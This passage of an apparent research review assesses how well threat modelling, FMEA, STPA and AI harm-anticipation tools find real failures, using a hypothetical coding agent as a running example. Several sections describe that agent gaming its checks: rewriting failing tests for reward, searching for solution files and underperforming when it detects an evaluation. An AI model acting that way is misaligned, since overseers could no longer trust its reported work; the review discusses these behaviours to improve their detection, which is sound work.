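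The teams missed most of the threats they were scored on, even though the catalogue in front of them listed those threats. The researchers did not count real threats outside the catalogue as misses, so the teams' recall for all real threats was probably even lower. If a team analysed the coding agent and was scored the same way, it could get full marks for finding every listed attack by an outsider, even if it never considered that the agent might rewrite the tests.

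A team can miss most of the threats in a catalogue and still improve its design. Before using STRIDE, the follow-up teams assumed that the system would identify users somehow. Afterwards they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to check that they were dealing with the real publisher. Scandariato and colleagues call these observations preliminary, but they are a reason not to conclude from a recall of 0.36 that the exercise is useless.

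### A replication and a test with professionals

In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students, mostly in pairs, analyse a home monitoring system. Half of the pairs examined each element of their diagram in turn, and the others examined each interaction between elements. Average precision was 0.40 for elements and 0.43 for interactions, compared with 0.62 and 0.58 in the original experiment, which had 110 students. The two variants did not differ significantly in precision in either experiment.

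Part of the drop comes from how the researchers marked the work. They counted an entry as wrong if it had no description or no stated assumption, even if the student had matched the right threat to the right element. One pair had 7 correct entries and 63 incorrect ones. The students also had about two hours, compared with four in the original experiment, and worked in smaller teams. Precision therefore depends heavily on the marking rules and the conditions, so neither 0.81 nor 0.40 is a fixed property of STRIDE. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, so their replication does not test the low recall figure from the earlier study.

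Professionals made fewer mistakes. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed two automotive industry teams with seven people in all, including one trainee. The teams had six hours to analyse a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. One team used ordinary STRIDE, and the other used eSTRIDE, a version in which participants first identify the most important assets and then concentrate on threats to them.

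The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, but only six were on both lists. Neither team reported anything that the researchers judged wrong. The STRIDE team found four high-priority threats, and the eSTRIDE team found the same four plus four more. The three experienced people on the STRIDE team therefore missed at least half of the high-priority threats.

The STRIDE team's perfect precision excludes another 15 entries that the researchers considered too vague to judge. If these counted as errors, the team's precision would be 12/27, or 44%. One of them read "The phone can be hacked", with no explanation of how. The eSTRIDE team recorded the same threat but included a specific way for an attacker to collect the data.

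Only one team used each technique, so the difference could be due to eSTRIDE or to the people using it. Tuma and colleagues suspect that team dynamics caused some of the differences in how the teams worked. The comparison does show that experience can nearly eliminate false alarms while some misses remain.

### Two hospital teams using FMEA

Shebl and colleagues compared FMEA teams' predictions with what had gone wrong in practice. In 2009, two multidisciplinary teams from different hospitals in the same English health service trust each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

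The researchers then searched the trust's incident database for the three years up to January 2009. Twenty-two reports fell within the scope of the analysis, and 13 of them (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 39% to 77%. Of the nine incidents the teams had not foreseen, two involved a prescription for the wrong route into the body and seven involved missed doses, the most common type of incident in the database.

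This result is more worrying than an ordinary failure of prediction, because the incidents had already happened in the teams' own hospitals. When the teams listed what could go wrong, they left out what went wrong most often. They did understand the procedure, since a researcher who shadowed pharmacists for two weeks and observed nurses and ward rounds found the same main steps that the teams had drawn. Perhaps a dose that nobody gives is easy to overlook when people go through a process step by step and ask how each step could go wrong.

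The teams' scores did not match the records either. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The one failure that a team expected every three or four days corresponded to an incident that staff had rated "rare". The teams also rated severity much higher, possibly because they imagined the worst effect each failure could have.

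Incident reports are an imperfect standard, since staff do not report everything and the reporters' ratings are also opinions. But Shebl and colleagues reasonably conclude that teams need sources of information besides their own experience. A search of the incident database before the meeting would have put missed doses on the list, which supports Raji and Dobbe's case for learning from real failures. The coding agent's team could do the equivalent by spending an hour reading other developers' published reports and its own training logs.

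### Estimating what both teams missed

Researchers can use the overlap between two teams' lists of failures to estimate how many both teams missed. The technique, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If a third of their next catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about a third of all the fish.

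In the hospital study, one team had found 17 of the 50 failures on the other team's list, or 34%. If that list is a fair sample of all the failures, the first team found about 34% of everything. The total is then:

estimated total = (failures on list A × failures on list B) / failures on both lists

estimated total = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

Each team therefore found about a third of the failures. Together they listed 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures, or 56% of the estimated total, and neither team found the other 64 or so. The incident database gave a similar combined figure, 59%. The two figures measure different things, however, because a common type of failure can account for many incidents.

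The formula assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. Neither assumption is realistic. People with similar training notice similar things, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimated total.

A made-up hospital shows how far wrong the estimate can be. Suppose 60 failures are obvious, and each team has a 50% chance of finding any one of them. Another 200 are obscure, and each team has only a 10% chance of finding any one of those. On average the results would be:

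| | Obvious failures | Obscure failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Found by each team | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Found by both teams | 15 | 2 | 17 |

The teams again find 50 failures each and share 17, so the formula again gives 147. But there are 260 failures, and each team has found only 19% of them. Adding another 100 failures that neither team could think of would not change any number in the bottom two rows, so the calculation can't reveal a blind spot that both teams share. The missed doses show that the real teams had at least one.

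Errors in matching the lists can instead make the estimate too high. If the teams described some of the same failures in different words, the true overlap may be larger than 17. With 25 shared failures, for example, the estimated total would fall from 147 to 100. Entries that are not real failures would also make the estimate too high, because two teams are unlikely to invent the same one. So 147 is a rough estimate, and it mainly undercounts failures that require knowledge neither team has.

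For the high-priority threats in the automotive study, the formula gives a total of 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, which would mean that the eSTRIDE team had found every one. Six hours of work by seven people is too little evidence for that conclusion.

Two teams reviewing the coding agent could easily overestimate how much they have found in this way. Suppose they both work from the product description, list 20 problems each and share 16. The estimated total is 25, so each team appears to have found 80% of the problems. If nobody on either team has seen a training run, both lists may omit reward hacking. A company would learn more by having people with different knowledge write the second list, such as the engineers who designed the reward. The lists would probably overlap less, which would lower the estimated share of problems found.

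### STPA at Google

The published evidence on STPA includes impressive finds but no measurement of recall. Much of it comes from Google, which uses the method to prevent outages in its own software. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, report five years of such work on dozens of critical internal systems. (This is Theo Klein, not the psychologist who devised the pre-mortem.)

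*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports the main result of Google's 2021 pilot study. Two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects, and Google judged that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google made this judgement after the incidents, and if the engineers already knew about them, they knew where to look. Calculating recall, the share of major incidents the analysis would have prevented, would also require the total number of major incidents.

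Falzone and Treynor Sloss report in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024) that later analyses found hundreds of scenarios that could have led to harm. Each analysis took some weeks of engineers' work, and teams could fix the problems before they caused an outage.

They illustrate the method with a 2021 outage at Google. A program there automatically reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received incorrect figures about one critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system waited several weeks before applying the change so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

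Engineers had put much more work into the program's calculations than into the data it received. STPA's questions about wrong or missing feedback lead directly to both faults.

The example shows that STPA can describe this kind of failure. It is weaker evidence that analysts would have found the failure in advance, because the outage had already happened. However, Falzone and Treynor Sloss add that Google has since anticipated similar problems in other systems. Google already investigates its outages, so it could measure recall fairly easily by counting how many outages in previously analysed systems were on the analysts' lists.

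Getting engineers to use STPA has been harder than getting results from it. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a three-day workshop that filled up within days of its announcement, but only about half of the people who registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not then try STPA on their own systems. An earlier course covered only the control structure, and participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. Low uptake limits STPA's effect, and Google had this problem even with in-house experts and examples from its own software to help persuade people.

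### STPA adapted for AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems. One predicts sepsis in premature babies and alerts their doctors. Another uses reinforcement learning to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third generates images from text, which artists use to plan videos. From this work they developed a guideline called PHASE, short for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems, which changes each of the four steps:

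1. Analysts consider a wider range of losses, including privacy and creativity as well as injury. They also draw the system's boundaries around how people develop and use the model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.
2. The control structure can change with the context. A sepsis alarm advises doctors in one hospital, but if another hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alarm effectively controls them.
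3. Analysts look for unsafe commands that result from malfunctions, from poor design or misuse, and from bad communication between teams.
4. They add loss scenarios in which a model's capabilities change, for example through retraining, and the existing safeguards no longer fit.

The fourth change is the most relevant to alignment, since it prompts a team to repeat its analysis whenever it retrains the coding agent. The boundary in the first step correctly directs attention to data and design decisions, where developers can intervene, and it brings the reward into the analysis. But it lets analysts examine the learned behaviour only from outside.

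Rismani and colleagues' examples of unsafe commands include a pump that delivers too little insulin, a false sepsis alarm and a badly chosen threshold for a safety filter. These are serious problems, but none involves a model competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers checked the hazards they found against published work and with experts. Such checks can catch implausible hazards, but they can't show what share of the real ones the researchers found. The work was also slow. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months.

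Hong and colleagues reduced the work of hazard analysis by having a language model, GPT-4o, do much of the listing. For an assistant that recommends hiking trails, they identified 20 groups of stakeholders and 145 possible losses. The model then produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars and, with human supervision, merged them into 50. The researchers admit that they would not have thought of many of these themselves, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

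A list of 50 hazards may well have better recall than one that people write in an afternoon, but Hong and colleagues offer it as an illustration and did not compare it with harms that occurred. Using a model also means that people have to judge entries instead of writing them. The researchers pursued only three of the 50 hazards, and the model suggested 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each of those. The hazards they present, including poor personalisation and no way to withdraw consent, are application harms. A model that receives only a product description is limited in the same way as a person would be.

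### How far the results apply to learned behaviour

Whether any of these studies could have detected success at finding alignment failures depends on what the researchers accepted as a real problem:

| Study | What counted as a real problem | When a learned shortcut would count |
|---|---|---|
| Gallop and colleagues, as Collins describes it | A risk that experts found creative and plausible, or one from the historical case | When the experts find it plausible |
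| Scandariato and colleagues | A threat in the catalogue that applied to the system | When someone has already added it to the catalogue |
| Tuma and colleagues | A threat with a realistic attack or a specific weakness | When participants can describe how it would happen |
| Shebl and colleagues | An incident that hospital staff had reported | When someone has noticed it and reported it |

All four standards favour problems that experts already recognise. Participants in these studies also had a catalogue, years of relevant experience or incident records in their own organisation, so recall will probably be lower for alignment failures that nobody has described.

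A team can compile a short catalogue of known forms of reward hacking from developers' reports. The students who used STRIDE had about 60 kinds of threat to consider, which seems to have overwhelmed them. A team with a dozen known shortcuts and one afternoon should do much better than 36%, provided that someone compiles the catalogue first. No comparable list exists of the goals that a model might learn by accident, so teams don't have this advantage with goal misgeneralisation.

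Machine learning teams are probably just as unaware of what they have missed as the students were. Neither a pre-mortem nor a threat model shows participants which entries are missing, whatever the subject. A team that has listed 30 harms for the coding agent will feel it has been thorough even if all 30 came from the product description.

The hospital teams' poor frequency estimates also suggest that engineers may guess badly how often an unreleased agent will alter tests. Those teams worked with the antibiotics and still judged the risks very differently from colleagues who reported incidents. Engineers can run the agent and count how often it alters tests, which is a better starting point than a score from 1 to 10, even if the agent sometimes recognises that it is in a trial.

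Engineers can also rule out false alarms more easily than hospital staff, who cannot deliberately withhold doses to see whether anyone notices. Because engineers can run the agent and quickly test many suspected shortcuts, they can work from a long list with many wrong entries, and can use a language model to help write it. False alarms are harder to rule out when the suspected failure would appear only after months of use or only in a customer's own systems.

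Finally, a list of failures goes out of date faster for a learned system. The hospital teams' work stays relevant as long as wards give antibiotics the same way. The coding agent's developers may change its reward and retrain it within weeks, and a shortcut absent from one version can appear in the next even if the product description stays the same.

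## Trials of tools that help machine learning practitioners list harms

Researchers have also tested software that suggests harms to people who build machine learning products. The participants are mostly engineers, data scientists and computing students, so these trials are closer to machine learning teams than the studies of newspaper software and hospital wards were. But they don't measure recall. In most of them, researchers count the harms people list, or ask whether the suggestions look sensible, without checking which harms are real.

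### Imagined harms and past incidents

The tools have two main designs. A generative tool uses a language model to produce possible harms from a description of the product. A retrieval tool searches a collection of past incidents for those involving the most similar products. For the coding agent, a generative tool might list a faulty repair that cancels a hospital's appointments, and a retrieval tool might return a news report about an earlier coding assistant that deleted a company's database.

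A generative tool's suggestions depend on its model and its instructions. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) warns that biases in a model's training data may carry over into the impacts it generates. Instructions can also narrow the range of suggestions. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prints the prompts of one brainstorming tool, which instruct the model to give a risk in under ten words and to use six categories: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction harms, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The risk "rewrites failing tests to earn its reward" is short enough but fits none of these categories well, so a model with these instructions will probably suggest a different risk that does.

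### The first tools

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), an early generative tool, draws up a grid with a row for each group of people affected and a column for each way the system could misbehave. It turns each cell into an unfinished story, such as one about a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejects. Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 then complete the story by describing the harm. For five uses, including hiring, loans and disease diagnosis, this produced 4,113 answers, and the researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless. People and the model together covered more kinds of harm than either did alone, though they also gave more answers. Nine responsible AI professionals who reviewed the results found harms that they thought they would have missed, but they warned that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with that of reviewing them.

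Whether AHA! could find an alignment failure depends on the behaviours entered in its columns. Buçinca and colleagues entered a classifier's errors, such as false positives and false negatives. In three of the five uses, switching from one type of error to the other significantly changed the mix of harms, so the behaviours entered affect the harms listed. A team could add a column for "The agent passes the tests without repairing the bug", but it would have to think of that failure first, and the tool would then only help it work out who gets hurt.

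Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in Farsight, a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions for a language model. It shows related news reports and an editable diagram of possible uses, the people affected and the harms to them. In the trial, 42 people at Google listed harms of an email summariser unaided, practised with a tool on another product, and then listed harms of an article summariser unaided. Those who practised with Farsight named 2.4 more harms the second time, and those who used a simplified version named three more. Practice with a written guide, which combined Microsoft's instructions with Shelby and colleagues' list of harms, made almost no difference.

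Seven raters scored all 989 harms from the trial for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the number of harms rising while their quality stayed the same. But agreement among the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores this noisy could easily hide a change in quality.

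Farsight also changed how participants began looking for harms. Before using it, most started with what could go wrong in the model or software, such as an incorrect summary, much as in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Afterwards, more of them started with who would use the product and for what. That is a good way to find application harms, but for the coding agent it could draw attention away from training, where reward hacking begins. The trial couldn't test this, because participants were examining prompts for a model that someone else had already trained.

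BLIP (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) is a retrieval tool that uses a language model to summarise harms reported in technology magazines and sort them by the aspect of life affected, such as health or politics. Nine computer science researchers used it to add an average of seven consequences each to those they could list from memory and an online search. Six others used it to look for consequences relevant to their own projects, and all of them found several, taking less than 15 minutes on average.

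*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to invent uses of facial recognition and assign each one a risk level under the European Union's AI Act. In studies, 25 practitioners found the uses realistic and rated 94.5% of the risk levels as accurate. These ratings measure how well the model applied the Act's categories, but not how often the uses it labels high-risk lead to harm.

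### An organisation where few people used the templates

People who volunteer to test a tool for anticipating harm probably care about the subject already. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to reach people who don't. They began by observing a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) practices in all its teams. Between April and November 2023 they sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They also interviewed five people and talked informally with two developers. The organisation did not allow recordings, so the researchers worked from notes on about 22 hours of observation.

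The governance team had prepared templates, step-by-step instructions and training, and coached people in using them. The data scientists mostly ignored all this. One completed only the part of a design template about data sources, because she needed it for her immediate task, and skipped the parts about fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation required it. Another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended.

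Nahar and colleagues asked one data scientist directly about possible concerns, who immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". They suspect that news coverage contributes to this attitude. People who have read only about gender and racial bias may conclude that a project involving neither raises no concerns, and so overlook privacy or safety.

The researchers studied a single organisation and saw meetings rather than daily work. Still, their observations suggest that every method described so far, including FMEA tables and value-sensitive design (VSD) questions, reveals very little if participants complete it without thinking.

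### Stories written to surprise

To solve this, the researchers showed practitioners short stories about harm from the practitioners' own products. The researchers call these "sticky stories", after a book on what makes ideas memorable. In one example, a company uses AI to plan lift maintenance. The system learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs. The one employee who depends on that lift gets trapped in it for hours during the annual shareholder meeting. News reports and an official investigation follow, and the company has to pay millions.

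A practitioner enters a description of the product, its purpose and a typical use. Software built around GPT-4o then produces the stories in eight steps:

1. Start from a fixed list of harm types, such as unequal access to opportunities and the erasure of minorities.
2. List the people affected, including some who are easy to overlook. For a film recommendation system, these might be the producers whose films it does not show.
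3. Add possible characteristics of each group, such as age, gender and ethnicity.
4. Write stories for each combination of harm and group.
5. Write them again, with the earlier versions as examples of what to avoid, so that the new ones are less predictable.
6. Sort the stories into ten clusters by similarity and take some from the five smallest clusters, where the unusual stories tend to be.
7. Revise each story up to three times for concrete detail and severity, with a second model checking the result.
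8. Choose the two stories with the most serious and widespread harm.

For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write ordinary stories of about the same length from a single instruction. They used GPT-4o to judge 120 stories of each type. It rated 99% of the sticky stories as severe and 78% as surprising, compared with 68% and 35% of the ordinary ones. Somewhat fewer of the sticky stories were relevant (89%, compared with 98%) because some were too dramatic.

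No step involves judging how likely a story is, and steps 5 and 6 are designed to favour unusual ones. This makes sense if the aim is to get people thinking, but a team that copied the stories directly into its list of risks could end up with a list that has low precision.

### The trial with 29 practitioners

Nahar and colleagues advertised their trial as a study of machine learning evaluation in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. They received 291 responses and obtained usable data on 29 practitioners, five of whom turned out to be committed advocates anyway.

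Each participant analysed a project of their own in two tasks based on Microsoft's impact assessment guide. One task asked about the allocation of resources and opportunities, and the other about output that stereotypes, demeans or erases groups of people. The order of the two was random. Everyone did their first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each participant either ordinary or sticky stories. The averages were:

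| Measure | Group with ordinary stories | Group with sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms named in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New harm categories in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| New harm subcategories in second task | 0.54 | 1.88 |

The paper's introduction states that sticky stories made people spend ten times longer identifying harms. Its results show that they spent twice as long, 16.6 minutes compared with 8.3 for people given ordinary stories. Compared with their own first task, participants spent 207% more time with sticky stories and 11% more with ordinary ones. Part of this difference arose because the sticky-story group had been faster on the first task, before anyone had seen a story. The effect remained large after the researchers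 adjusted for this.

The introduction also gives a figure of five times as many new categories. The results nearly match it, with 1.38 compared with 0.31, or about four and a half times as many. Even with sticky stories, people named only about two harms in 15 minutes.

The count of new categories may also overstate the stories' benefit. The researchers sorted participants' answers by the same AHA! harm categories they had drawn on to choose harm types for the stories, so a participant could gain a new category by borrowing a harm from a story. But the recordings suggest that participants did more than borrow. Fifteen people with sticky stories expressed surprise or enthusiasm, compared with two with ordinary stories, and several connected a story to their own experience. Participants skimmed the stories and tried to copy them only in the group with ordinary ones. The five advocates behaved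 much the same with either type, so sticky stories seem to mainly help people who would otherwise do the minimum.

One participant worked on code generation, so the case is directly relevant to the coding agent. This person began by saying that societal harms in the field were very low, spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. The participant at first found the sticky stories "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", then conceded that a model could fit English too closely and serve projects in other languages worse. This is a real improvement on listing no harms, but the harm identified is an application harm.

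Two months later, the researchers wrote to the 25 participants for whom enough time had passed, and nine replied. All six from the sticky-story group described concrete changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or setting stricter standards for labelling. The participant who worked on code generation reported adding safety checks on training data. Of the three from the other group, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, one had changed nothing, and one had plans but had not started. These replies are encouraging because acting on a warning is the last stage of catching a failure. But people who had made changes were probably more willing to answer, and nobody checked the reported changes. Nahar and colleagues say nine replies are too few for statistical conclusions.

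Both tasks asked only about fairness, so participants had no reason to write that a model might game its tests or hide what it had done. The trial therefore could not show whether sticky stories help people find alignment failures. Researchers could adapt the method by changing the list in step 1. If the list included "The system scores well without doing the task", the software might write a story about a clinic whose coding agent altered a test for a dosage calculator, letting an error reach patients. Such a story might persuade a bored engineer to look at the training logs. Someone would still have to put the failure on the list, and nobody has yet tried this version.

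### RiskLens and the need for a precedent

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a more systematic retrieval tool. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. A language model describes every product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The tool then scores how relevant an incident is to a product:

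relevance = σ(1.178 × same technology + 1.058 × same field + … + 0.503 × text similarity + constant)

Each "same" term is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 otherwise. The omitted terms cover the other six features. The tool learned the weights from examples, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For the coding agent, an incident with the same technology and field gains 1.178 + 1.058 = 2.236 before σ is applied. One that matches only on how users interact with the product gains 0.489, so it will probably rank much lower. Users see the five highest-scoring incidents, along with generated scenarios and suggested safeguards.

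Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens with a simpler method that ranks incidents only by how similar their descriptions are to the product's. They used GPT-4o to rate which method's incident was more relevant for 50 products kept out of training. GPT-4o selected the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%).

GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from which RiskLens learned its weights, so it was judging the results of a tool trained to predict its own ratings. As the main safeguard, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and reached the same verdict as GPT-4o on 86% of them. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's judgements were arbitrary, but the check was small and the researcher had helped build the tool.

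The researchers then applied the original model to 150 products from the following twenty months, and it won 128 of 150 comparisons, or 85.3%. The ranking therefore still worked on newer products, even though the share of autonomous agents had risen from 1.0% to 18.0%. Because the judge again scored relevance, the result does not show that the tool predicted anything. To test prediction, the researchers would have to list the top incidents for each product, then check later whether similar failures occurred. They could start with the 1,688 incidents they added for those twenty months.

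A retrieval tool can only rank what is in its collection, so it favours failures with a precedent. Suppose the coding agent could fail in ten ways, and journalists have reported six of them for other products. Even a perfect ranking could then find at most 60% of the failures. The tool would also tend to miss the less dramatic failures, since a copied fix is much less likely to make the news than a deleted database.

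The original eight features also describe the product, not its training. Two coding agents with identical descriptions would be matched to the same incidents, even if one was rewarded in training for passing tests and the other for satisfying an expert reviewer. After their user study, Tang and colleagues added 13 more features, including the failure mechanism, which could help if the product description mentions the reward. A team could also add developers' technical reports to the collection. The Qwen Team's account of agents that searched for solution files would then be an obvious match for the coding agent, although that behavior never caused a public incident.

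With the extra features, RiskLens won 91.4% of comparisons. That figure is not directly comparable with 86.2%, because the researchers also gave the judge new criteria, based on the same user feedback as the features.

The user study had 21 participants, all graduate students or researchers familiar with AI. Each diagrammed a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revised it after using the tool. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One said that the incidents had turned a "gut feeling" into a judgement that felt more defensible. The study had no control group, and no independent raters assessed the plans. People may rate a second draft higher because they have spent more time on it.

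### ECHO: from biases to harms

The other tools mostly start from a product's uses, but ECHO starts from causes inside the development process. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) chose five types of bias that can enter a system through its data, measurements, design, evaluation or use. They wrote a short scenario for each bias in two fields, disease diagnosis and hiring, and presented each scenario from the viewpoints of four groups, including patients and developers, which made 40 combinations. After an introductory lecture, 251 students each read two combinations and chose up to two harms from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for all 40.

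The researchers put the most frequent answers in a grid of groups and biases. The links between biases and harms varied with the field and the group affected. The grid contains students' predictions, not evidence of what biased systems do, and most of these students knew little about the subject beforehand.

Measurement bias, one of the five biases, comes close to the cause of reward hacking. It arises when developers use a stand-in that poorly captures what they care about, such as treating passing tests as proof of a correct repair. A scenario about such a stand-in could lead a team to ask what a system will learn if training rewards it. But ECHO's next question is who gets hurt and how, and the answers come from a fixed list, such as lost opportunities or privacy violations. Tantalaki and colleagues even removed harms to society as a whole from that list because they are hard to trace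 to particular development decisions. The list had no option for a student who realised that the system might learn to exploit the measure.

### What the trials measured

The table shows the main outcomes of each trial. A dash means that the outcome was not among them.

| Tool and trial | Time | Number of harms | Variety | Rated quality | Later incidents prevented | Categories or prompts offered |
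|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA!, Buçinca and colleagues | – | – | Yes | Whether answers made sense | – | Classifier errors |
| Farsight, Wang and colleagues | – | Yes | – | Likelihood and severity | – | Uses, people affected, harms |
| BLIP, Pang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Aspects of life affected |
| ExploreGen, Herdel and colleagues | – | – | – | Realism of uses, accuracy of risk levels | – | Risk levels in EU law |
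| Sticky stories, Nahar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Two fairness goals |
| RiskLens, Tang and colleagues | – | – | Self-reported | Relevance of incidents, users' own plans | – | Past incidents with similar features |
| ECHO, Tantalaki and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | Five biases, four groups of harms |

None of the seven trials included an alignment failure for participants to find, and none checked predictions against later events. In some trials participants could write freely, so someone could have named reward hacking, but it would have counted as just one more harm. The gains in number and variety are therefore good evidence that prompts help people list more application harms, but hardly any evidence about whether prompts help them find alignment failures.

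A fairer trial could use an existing tool and a trained coding agent whose shortcuts researchers already know from its logs. The researchers would give practitioners the product description and an account of the reward, then ask half of them to list harms alone and half to use the tool. Counting the known shortcuts on each list would measure recall directly. The researchers could also run the agent to check suggestions that were not in the logs, since some might be real.

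## Studies of what happens inside engineering teams

Researchers running a trial recruit the participants and set aside time for the task, but in a company someone has to call the meeting, get the right people to come and persuade a busy team to act on the findings. Company rules and European law now settle some of these matters. Interview studies show how people handled them around 2022, when fewer rules applied.

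### What companies and the law require

Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022), which applied to all the company's AI systems, required teams to complete an Impact Assessment early in development, typically while defining the product. Reviewers had to approve the assessment before development started. Teams then had to update it at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. A team that followed these rules for the coding agent would have a list of harms well before reinforcement learning began.

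The list would mostly concern the product. According to Microsoft's guide to the assessment, the parts that need teamwork cover intended uses, the people affected, fairness, adverse impacts and potential harms. These are good prompts for identifying harms caused by the application. One requirement in the Standard comes close to covering reward hacking. For each model, the team must record how well the output represents the intended concept. An engineer could answer that a change that passes the tests does not always fix the problem. The Standard also tells teams to reconsider the "objective function", the quantity that training optimises, but the purpose is to improve results for demographic groups that the system serves badly. Other organisations have also used the form. *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* is a team's completed form for a chatbot that gives people information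 about the New Zealand government.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes separate requirements for models, platforms and applications, with extra ones for cases such as AI agents. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software selects the requirements that apply. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. It also reviewed more than 450 "sensitive uses", which could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. A coding agent for software companies might well meet none of these criteria.

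European rules go further for a few companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers the most advanced models. A company that signs it must do the following before it puts a model on the market:

1. List the risks that could stem from the model, using information about similar models and past incidents, and add the risks that the code specifies.
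2. Write scenarios for each risk.
3. Test the model, including with open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour.
4. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be.
5. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and proceed only if they are.

The company must also run lighter tests at chosen points during development. The code is voluntary, the European Commission explains, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, while Meta has not signed.

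This procedure explicitly covers alignment failures. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, notes that the sources of risk in the code's appendix include misalignment with human intent and evasion of human oversight. The code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms in it. Staff at these companies therefore have to consider such failures even if nobody at the meeting would have thought of them. Signatories must also allow a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar past assessments were. To do that properly, someone has to compare old assessments with what happened later.

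But these duties reach few teams. The experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The duties also concern large-scale risks from a model, so an agent that alters a test in one customer's project falls far below the threshold. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will bind more product makers, but their new starting date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

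### Who comes to the meeting

Three interview studies describe what people did in practice. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but only two were engineers. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly on AI. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. Their study concerns ordinary software and infrastructure. All three studies predate today's coding agents, so they are better evidence about how organisations behave than about current AI practice.

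At the companies that Rismani and colleagues studied, an assessment usually began with someone mapping possible harms, alone or, if there was time, with product managers, ethicists and engineers. They read about related technologies and imagined best and worst cases. Engineers then tested for unequal allocation, demeaning portrayals and worse service for some groups. Both the brainstorming and the tests focused on application harms. But the researchers had asked about "social and ethical risks", so a participant who also worried about reward hacking had little reason to mention it.

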